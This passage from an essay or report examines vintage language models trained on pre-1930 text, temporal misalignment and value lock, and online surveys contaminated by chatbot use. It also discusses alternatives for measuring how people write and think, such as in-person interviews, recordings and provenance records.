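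Talkie's low score on later events is informative only because its score on earlier ones is fairly high. The London model scored 0.5 per cent before its cut-off and zero after it, but it recalls too little for the zero to show that its training data is clean. If talkie recalled leaked events as readily as legitimate ones, the results would suggest that about 1.7 per cent of the later events had got into its training data (0.9/53.3). The true share could well be higher, since an event mentioned in only a handful of documents is harder to recall than one covered widely in newspapers. It could also be lower, since some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

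I would worry less about presidents than about attitudes, which these tests don't cover.

Luo and colleagues concede that TypewriterLM may have picked up social values from after 1913, and that finding them would require asking specific questions and judging each answer. A modern introduction to an old novel, for example, can carry a modern view of empire without mentioning any fact that would reveal its date. This kind of leak is more damaging than a factual one for anyone who wants a cultural baseline.

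### Modern models in period dress

Vintage models would be unnecessary if a modern model could imitate the past well enough. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and asked it to continue them in the same style. A program trained to date prose then estimated when each text was written. Its estimates peaked in the early twentieth century for the real books and in the twenty-first for GPT-4o's continuations. Showing GPT-4o 20 examples instead of one did not help.

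They also trained a small vintage model, GPT-1914, on books from 1880 to 1914. Its sentences made less sense than GPT-4o's, but the program dated them almost exactly as it dated real sentences from the period. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 period passages did equally well on this measure.

People were harder to fool. Underwood and colleagues chose subjects that readers understood differently before 1914, such as Alsace, which was then German, and beriberi, which many doctors blamed on a fungus. Experts saw four answers to each question and had to pick the one from a real book. They were right 56 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and chose the fine-tuned model's answer 30 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning for this test cost $29.50, while training GPT-1914 would have cost about $1,440 at commercial prices.

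Newer models are much better at this. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 866 questions from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. On questions that asked for a passage suited to a given time and social setting, GPT-4o scored 26, the chat version of talkie 33 and GPT-6 Astra 71, on a scale where authentic answers average 90. The dating program placed GPT-6 Astra's prose only about four years from the target date on average.

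The models' remaining errors caricature the period, with "thee" and "thou" where no Victorian novelist would have put them and female characters who are too pious. Because these errors tend to exaggerate how different the past was, a researcher who used GPT-6 Astra as a stand-in for the writers of 1884 would overestimate how much people have changed since then.

Talkie outperformed its web-trained twin when the researchers tested probabilities instead of free writing. They gave each model several ways to fill a gap in a period text and checked which one it assigned the highest probability. The version of talkie without post-training ranked the authentic wording first in 39.5 per cent of cases, and its twin did so in 18.2 per cent. The two models differ only in their training text, so this is good evidence that training on old text captures something about old usage that web training does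 not. Underwood and colleagues still think that no model they tested is accurate enough for serious historical experiments of this kind.

The corpus behind talkie mixes many decades, so the model does not represent 1930 alone. When asked to write for a particular year, its chat version sounded almost 13 years too modern on average. 1930 is also the wrong baseline for measuring the effect of chatbots, because the comparison would include nine decades of ordinary change. *Wieszcz-XIX* describes two families of models that would suit this purpose better: TiMaGPT, with yearly cut-offs from 2011 to 2022, and ChronoGPT, with yearly cut-offs from 1999 to 2024. Their makers built them for forecasting, so that a model would not be trained on text about the events it is supposed to predict. For a common phrase such as "Best regards", it is simpler to count it in an archive than to train a model.

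### Text that goes out of date

Developers who anchor a model keep some old text in its training data, whereas the makers of talkie used only old text. In a sense, all developers already anchor their models. The historian Benjamin Breen points out in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* that commercial models learn from Sanskrit commentaries and Victorian advertisements as well as Reddit. The question is how strongly a developer should hold later models to such text, and what the drawbacks are.

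One cost is temporal misalignment, the mismatch in date between a model's training text and the text it has to deal with. Lazaridou and colleagues measured it in *Mind the Gap* (2021) by training models on news and scientific abstracts up to a certain date and testing them on text from the following two years. Perplexity was 6 to 16 per cent higher than for models whose equally large training sets included the test period. The difference grew as the text got newer, and using a bigger model did not solve the problem.

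Luu and colleagues extended this to eight practical tasks in *Time Waits for No One!* (2022), with data from social media, science, news and reviews. The drop in performance varied by task. It was fast for guessing Twitter users' politics and slow for rating restaurant reviews. Further pre-training on recent text helped, but much less than fine-tuning on labelled examples from the period being tested.

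Those models were small and could not look anything up. A chatbot with a search engine can now find out who won last week's election, so stale facts matter less than they did, but stale style is still a problem. Luo and colleagues took everyday scenes that need no modern knowledge, such as cooking and fishing, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite them as if they were from before 1800, with biscuits baked at the hearth instead of cookies. Qwen3-4B's score for choosing the right ending fell from 66 to 54 per cent, while TypewriterLM's rose from 36 to 40. The facts needed were much the same, so most of the change presumably came from the wording. Since Claude wrote the old versions, some of that wording may be pastiche, but the vintage models did score higher on them than on the originals.

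An anchored model would have the same mismatch in reverse, handling the language of its old corpus well but gradually getting worse at the language of its users.

### Value lock

Norms also go out of date as social movements change how people talk, often deliberately, to challenge a dominant account of events. A model trained on text from before the change keeps producing the older account, and products that depend on the model help keep it in use. Bender, Gebru and colleagues called this "value lock" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021).

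Bender and colleagues' main example is Black Lives Matter. As the movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered police shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and went back to write or revise articles about earlier cases. A model trained on Wikipedia before then would have missed both the new articles and the revised accounts of earlier cases. Bender and colleagues add that retraining is expensive, and that a retrained model would rely on news coverage, which often neglects peaceful protest.

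Vintage models have value lock by design. Levine and colleagues warn that talkie can offend users, and Ranke-4B's developers planned to give access only to researchers. Nobody proposes releasing such a model to the public as an assistant. A developer who anchored a commercial model to text from before 2022 would introduce a milder form of the same problem, and users would have less reason to expect it.

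The argument was about models that stay fixed, so it fits current practice less well. Developers now release new models every few months, train them on recent web crawls and adjust their values in post-training. The argument would apply fully only if developers responded to contamination by going back to old text.

It also assumes that the newer norm is the better one. Bender and colleagues are thinking of movements for inclusion, but a government can change public language too. The public web page from which someone removed every mention of trans people is newer than the version it replaced, and a model anchored to the earlier version would preserve those mentions. Fixed text preserves whatever people wrote at the time, so whether it helps depends on what changed afterwards.

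### A fixed anchor and moving norms

A toy model illustrates how these effects combine. It does not describe any real system, and it reduces a culture's norms to a position on a single scale, such as how warm people's emails are.

Suppose the model starts at 0, the position of the old corpus. In each generation it drifts by d, and the developer then pulls it back towards the corpus by a share w of the distance:

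new offset = (1 − w) × (old offset + d)

The offset stops changing when the pull exactly cancels the drift, which happens at

offset = (1 − w) × d / w

With w = 0.2 this is 4d. The model reaches 3.6d after ten generations and then barely moves. Without the anchor, it would reach 100d after a hundred generations.

Suppose people's own norms move by v in each generation, for reasons unrelated to AI. After t generations they are at v × t, while the anchored model is still near 4d. The gap eventually grows by v per generation, without limit. Weakening the pull to w = 0.1 moves the model's stopping point from 4d to 9d, but the gap still grows.

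The gap can shrink before it grows. If people move in the same direction as the model but at a tenth of the speed, they catch up with it after about 40 generations. A developer who checked at that moment would find that the model matched its users exactly. A hundred generations later, people would be 10d past it.

### Only Cicero's words

Some Renaissance scholars tried anchoring their own writing to old text. Medieval Latin had moved a long way from the language of ancient Rome, so the strictest reformers, known as Ciceronians, decided to use only words that had been used by Cicero, who had been dead for more than 1,500 years.

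Erasmus made fun of strict imitators of Cicero in his dialogue *Ciceronianus* (1528). Its hero, Nosoponus, has read only Cicero for seven years and has compiled an index of Cicero's vocabulary that is almost too heavy to carry. He won't use a verb form unless Cicero used it, and he can spend a whole night writing a single sentence.

Another speaker, Bulephorus, makes the serious objection. Cicero spoke well because he suited his words to his own time. Religion, government, laws and customs have changed since then, so anyone who wants to speak as fittingly as Cicero did must often speak quite unlike him. A strict Ciceronian has no words for much of Christianity and ends up calling God "Jupiter". Erasmus describes a Good Friday sermon in Rome whose preacher said a great deal about ancient heroes and hardly anything about Christ.

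In the terms of the toy model, the Ciceronians had set w close to 1. This stopped the drift, and usefully so, because a fixed standard let educated people across Europe read one another. But the world they had to write about had changed over fifteen centuries. Erasmus wanted writers to keep learning from Cicero, along with many other authors, and then say what their own time required.

The rule that Luo and colleagues applied to TypewriterLM's answers is very similar to Nosoponus's, and both use a program to check every word. The rule makes sense for Luo and colleagues because they want a model that can't talk about 1918, but an assistant for people living now needs to be able to talk about 1918 and later.

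### Fresh text, reserved text and dated text

Erasmus's answer corresponds to adding fresh human text in every generation, so that the anchor moves with the people who write it. In the toy model, the distance between the model and current human text then settles at

(1 − w) × (d − v) / w

With w = 0.2 and v = 0.1d, this is 3.6d, and it stays there. Fresh text also brings new facts and new norms. But each time, someone has to obtain it and verify that people wrote it, when detectors are unreliable for single pages and many owners of good text want payment.

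Fresh text is a good anchor only as long as the people writing it are independent of the models, and some of them already talk like chatbots. Suppose that people have no other reason to change, but that in each generation they move 5 per cent of the way towards the latest model. The distance between people and model settles at about 3.3d, less than the 4d under a fixed anchor, but the people and the model both keep moving. After a hundred generations, people are about 16d from where they started. A developer who compares the model only with current human text would see the smaller gap and conclude that things had improved.

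Developers would be able to detect this with old text reserved for measurement, because that text stays at 0. It can't cause value lock, since the model never learns from it. The developer gives up some training material, which is a real loss for a small language, though a modest sample is enough for most counts. Keeping the text out of training is harder. Underwood and colleagues think it is too late to create a truly secret test from the historical record, since the past is finite and much of it is public. But they found that obscure books still work. Four models, asked to fill in unusual names from 16 of the books, got none right in 240 attempts.

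Measurement doesn't correct anything by itself, either, since someone still has to decide whether a movement of 16d was a bad thing.

Stating the date of every source is, in principle, the easiest of these remedies. It lets a model learn what people wrote in 1913 and what they write now without blending the two. *Wieszcz-XIX* mentions work from 2022 that built dates into a model so that users could ask what was true in a given year. Current models also respond to dates in a prompt. When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the wrong date and setting for each question, its score for writing suitable passages fell from 68 to 54.

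That result also shows the danger of wrong labels, and correct ones are scarce. Most crawled pages carry no date, and the journal volumes from 1964 show that even a library's dates can be wrong by decades. Developers are not always clear about their own models' training cut-offs. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the cut-offs stated by developers, those given by models when asked, and those inferred from tests of the models' knowledge. For Claude Sonnet 4, the developer's date was January 2025, the model's answer was April 2024, and the test pointed to two dates, February 2023 and December 2024.

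Labeling text by date also leaves users to choose which period the model should answer for. Someone who asks how to address a letter to a married woman could get the right answer for 1913 or for today, and most people won't say which they want. The developer has to pick a default, sensibly the present, and that again requires recent human text.

For training, fresh text therefore seems a better anchor than old text, despite the cost. Old text is more useful as a fixed point for measurement, where its age does no harm. Both kinds of text are more useful when they are dated. A developer with too little fresh text might still prefer anchoring to old text over having no anchor. In the toy model, a model with a fixed anchor stays closer to people than one without, unless people move in the same direction as the drift and at more than half its speed. In that case, the anchored model eventually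 ends up further from them.

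## Online surveys and the search for living human reference points

Old text can show how people wrote in 2021, but to learn what people are like now, researchers have to ask or observe them, and they increasingly do this online. They often recruit through crowdwork platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific, where people earn a small sum for each short task and so have a reason to let a chatbot do it.

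### Summaries that people were paid to write

In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West tested how often crowd workers used chatbots to do their tasks (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They paid 44 MTurk workers a dollar per summary to condense medical abstracts into about 100 words. The task came from an older study of how information gets lost as people pass a message along, so a chatbot's summary would have been useless for that study.

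The researchers trained a classifier on the older study's human summaries and on 320 summaries by ChatGPT. It labelled 46 per cent of the 46 new summaries as AI-written, or 33 per cent when the researchers required near certainty. With so few summaries, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 20 to 61 per cent. The researchers had also logged keystrokes, which showed that five workers' summaries contained no pasted text. The classifier labelled all five as human.

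The follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), used the same task on Prolific. Estimated AI use was 27.6 per cent among workers under no restrictions and 15.9 per cent among those whom the researchers asked directly not to use AI and who saw the abstract as an image, which they couldn't copy as text. The AI summaries kept more of the essential information than the human ones but were more alike. Of 31 workers who had almost certainly used AI, only 11 admitted it, so asking workers is a poor way to measure AI use.

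Summarising a medical abstract is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot, so these rates are not a good guide to online research in general. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) give the best current measurement in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the chat histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and matched them with 712,930 tasks the workers submitted between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had helped with 1 per cent of the submissions, and the rate did not rise over that period. Two thirds of the workers had used it for at least one task, but 5 per cent of them accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions.

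The true rate may be somewhat higher, since three quarters of these workers also used other AI services, whose histories the researchers didn't have. More than half of the assisted submissions included AI help with attitudes, preferences or other personal answers, which a cultural baseline needs. The platform gave workers little reason to stop, since they were paid for all 60 assisted submissions where the instructions had visibly forbidden AI.

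### Respondents who may not be people

A person who uses a chatbot for one survey answer still controls the rest, but Westwood (2025) showed that an automated respondent could complete a whole survey and pass as a person. Westwood called this a potentially existential threat to online survey research. The District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025) reprints the abstract.

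Survey researchers objected that a threat can be possible without being common. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out that passing a single survey is much easier than keeping up a credible account on a platform that tracks identity and behaviour across many surveys. One of the five researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, called the threat "more hypothetical than empirical" for now.

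Bradley relies on *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 study led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, with 5,200 respondents. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific paid for the study and built its detection tool, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the tool. University researchers have since made their own estimates. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, also gave their tests to 211 people in person to see how often real people fail them. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for signs of pasted AI answers in a survey about drones, with about 50 people per platform.

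| Source | What it counts | MTurk | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | People who probably used AI for written answers | 83.7% | 8% (Prolific) |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality* | Automated respondents | 11–16% | At most 1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Respondents who failed an AI test | 41% | 6% (Prolific) to 19.6% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | Not studied | 1% (Prolific) |

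MTurk does worst in every comparison, and it stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. The rates for Prolific are low even in the studies it didn't fund. Of the people tested in person, 2.4 per cent failed at least one AI test. Correcting Prolific's 6 per cent for this rate of false alarms leaves about 3.7 per cent, and with only 200 respondents, even that could be due to chance.

People who cheat without AI are still the larger problem. In a November 2024 online poll of 11,114 US adults, Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, judged 1 per cent of the written answers to be probably AI, though subtler cases may have gone undetected. But 10 per cent of respondents claimed to have visited the International Space Station. Many supposed bots on MTurk also turned out to be people in India, according to the Association for Psychological Science's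 *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. When researchers at the survey company CloudResearch showed suspicious workers pictures of objects such as an aubergine, 96 per cent gave the Indian English names, such as "brinjal".

How much a small share of AI respondents distorts a survey depends on how common the opinion being measured is. If 1 per cent of respondents are automated and all of them say yes, an opinion that 40 per cent of people hold appears to have 40.6 per cent support. An opinion that 0.5 per cent hold appears to have about 1.5 per cent support, three times its true level. Online surveys can therefore still measure common attitudes, but they are poor at measuring the rare ones that variance loss would remove first.

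AI answers also distort survey results unevenly. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that AI-generated respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. A survey with many such respondents would make groups look more different from each other, and their members more alike, than they really are.

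### Sincere answers after years of chatbots

In all these cases, AI answers in a person's place. But long exposure to AI can also change what people think or how they put it, and so affect answers they give sincerely and in their own words. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) calls this residual spillover. It cites the rise of AI-favoured words in speech and evidence that even brief use of a chatbot can narrow the range of ideas people have later without it.

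Suppose 30 per cent of people would prefer a warm sign-off if chatbots had never existed, and years of reading AI emails have raised this to 40 per cent. In an online survey about sign-offs, 5 per cent of the answers come from chatbots, which always choose the warm one, so the result is 43 per cent. Interviewers who watch people answer would get 40 per cent, because supervision removes the chatbots' answers. They could not recover the original 30 per cent, because people would be sincerely reporting preferences that AI had already changed.

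Rilla and colleagues also list live supervised sessions as a measure against spillover. These sessions can work against one form of spillover, in which people behave differently because they suspect that their partner in an experiment is a machine, but not against habits that people bring with them.

The 40 per cent is the right answer if a researcher wants to know what people prefer in 2026, but it is contaminated if the aim is to learn what they would prefer without AI. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* asks when researchers should start treating AI's influence as part of how people normally respond, and argues that they have to specify what each study is meant to measure.

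### Interviews, recordings and exam papers

An in-person interview establishes who gave which answer, and when. But it leaves out people who won't open the door or talk to strangers, and it may get more polite answers than an anonymous form would. Gordon told Retraction Watch that in-person samples are usually less diverse than online ones. This criticism is fair for studies that recruit students on a campus, but it doesn't apply to interviews at randomly chosen addresses.

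Pew Research Center invites people by post from a random sample of US home addresses, so nobody can sign up with 50 false identities. Its *Q&A* estimates that someone who used AI to answer its surveys could earn about $22 a month, compared with a hypothetical $30,000 from five automated accounts on sites open to anyone. But Pew's panel members answer online or by phone, and the Center concedes that they could consult a chatbot. Only an interviewer in the room can rule that out, and interviewers are expensive. In-person interviewing should keep working as long as someone pays for it, unless people start wearing earpieces or glasses that suggest answers.

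Recorded conversation shows what people do, which may differ from what they tell an interviewer. It can show which words they use when they have no time to look anything up. Podcasts are plentiful, but their speakers choose to talk in public, often for a living. Private conversation would be more representative, though everyone in it has to consent, and people who know they are being recorded may speak more carefully. Existing recordings will keep their value, but new ones found online will need more checking because AI can now produce a convincing conversation between two voices.

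Handwriting shows what a person can compose alone only if someone supervises it, since anyone can copy out a chatbot's text. School exams produce supervised handwriting every year from people of the same age under similar conditions, so a researcher could compare essays from 2019 and 2029 if someone kept them. But exams leave out nearly all adults, as well as pupils who need a keyboard, and hardly anyone writes to a friend as they write for an examiner. Pupils may also have learned from a chatbot what a good essay sounds like. This source will disappear wherever exams move to computers, unless the computers are offline and supervised.

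### People who rarely use AI

As a comparison group, people who have never taken up chatbots can show how people write and think without using AI themselves, but they are not necessarily free of its influence.

People who don't use chatbots are also hard to find online. Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers and found that 63 per cent used ChatGPT at least weekly. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) acknowledges that its Prolific respondents reported more AI use than respondents in other recent surveys, probably because people who join such a platform spend more time online. A researcher who recruits non-users on Prolific gets people who avoid chatbots but fill in web surveys for money, and misses those who are hardly online.

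Non-users are not a random sample of the population, because people choose whether to use AI, and their reasons can also affect whatever else a researcher measures. Suppose half of young people and a fifth of older people prefer a warm sign-off, and chatbots have no effect on either group. If three quarters of users are young but only a quarter of non-users are, 42.5 per cent of users and 27.5 per cent of non-users will prefer the warm sign-off, a 15-point gap due entirely to age.

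If people who avoid chatbots differ in age from those who use them, a researcher can remove that difference by comparing people of the same age. Other reasons for avoiding chatbots are harder to adjust for. For example, someone who avoids them because they find the style insincere would probably have disliked warm sign-offs in 2019, before chatbots were widely used.

Non-users also receive emails that chatbots wrote, read AI text on the web and work with people who have picked up its phrases. If chatbots have raised the warm share by 10 points among users and by 6 points among everyone else, the gap between the groups is 4 points, less than half of the effect on users. Some non-users may instead avoid anything that sounds like AI, which would widen the gap. The raw difference between users and non-users could therefore overstate or understate the effect on users.

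People who don't use AI will become a worse comparison group as AI use spreads. When 40 per cent of people don't use it, many of them are fairly ordinary. If only 3 per cent don't use it, they will probably be unusual in many other ways, and few of them will have friends who don't use it either.

### Signed files

Provenance records attach evidence of origin to a file instead of trying to infer it from the content. The best-known standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies. A camera or program that supports C2PA adds a cryptographically signed record of how the file was made. Editing software can add further signed entries. If someone changes the file without recording the change, the signature no longer matches.

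A digital signature can establish that a certain device or program signed a file and that nobody has altered it since. This is useful evidence for a photograph but much weaker evidence for writing, because a word processor can accurately record that someone typed every letter of a text they were copying from a chatbot. The signature also can't show whether the writer has picked up a chatbot's style.

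The records leave out everything made before the standard existed and everything made on devices that don't support it. They may also leave out people who need to stay anonymous. Many websites strip the records from uploaded files, so a missing record isn't evidence of who made something. The evidence lasts as long as the signing keys stay secret, the cryptography remains unbroken and somebody maintains a list of trustworthy signers.

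### What a study begun now could measure

None of these sources provides people with no exposure to AI. A study that starts now can still compare people with different amounts of exposure and follow the same people as their exposure changes.

Researchers could draw a random sample of addresses, interview people in person every year, and collect their chat histories with consent. The histories are needed because people underreport their AI use. Among the weekly ChatGPT users whom Sehgal and colleagues observed, 68 per cent had used it on a Prolific task. If 63 per cent of all workers are weekly users, and those users resemble the ones observed, at least 43 per cent of all workers have used it on a task. When asked directly, 11 per cent said they had ever used AI on a task, and a method that hid individual answers raised this only to 14 per cent. The observed workers may have completed more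 tasks than most, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Following the same people over time removes the effect of lasting differences between them, such as the older generation's taste in sign-offs. Suppose that between 2027 and 2030 the warm share rises by 4 points among people whose chatbot use stayed the same and by 6 points among people whose use grew by five hours a week. The extra 2 points are an estimate of the effect of the additional use, provided nothing else in those people's lives changed along with it. A new office job, for example, could bring both more chatbot use and more emails to sign off. Paying a randomly chosen group to give up chatbots for some months would avoid this problem, though it would show only how quickly habits fade.

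The 4 points that everyone shares are harder to interpret, because they combine AI's influence through other people with ordinary change. Comparing workplaces can help separate the two. If non-users change faster in offices where many people use chatbots than in similar offices where few do, some of the influence is probably passing from person to person.

Researchers can't confidently extrapolate from such a study to people with no exposure to AI. Suppose the first weekly hour of chatbot use raises the warm share from 30 to 38 per cent, and each further hour adds one point. If researchers can find only people who use chatbots for one to five hours a week, they will see the share rise from 38 to 42 per cent. A straight line through those figures would put the share among non-users at 37 per cent, when it is actually 30.

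An older survey could reveal this error. The General Social Survey, for example, has asked Americans many of the same questions since 1972. If interviewers had asked people about their sign-offs face to face in 2019 and found 30 per cent, the estimate of 37 per cent would look doubtful, although ordinary change since 2019 could explain some of the difference.
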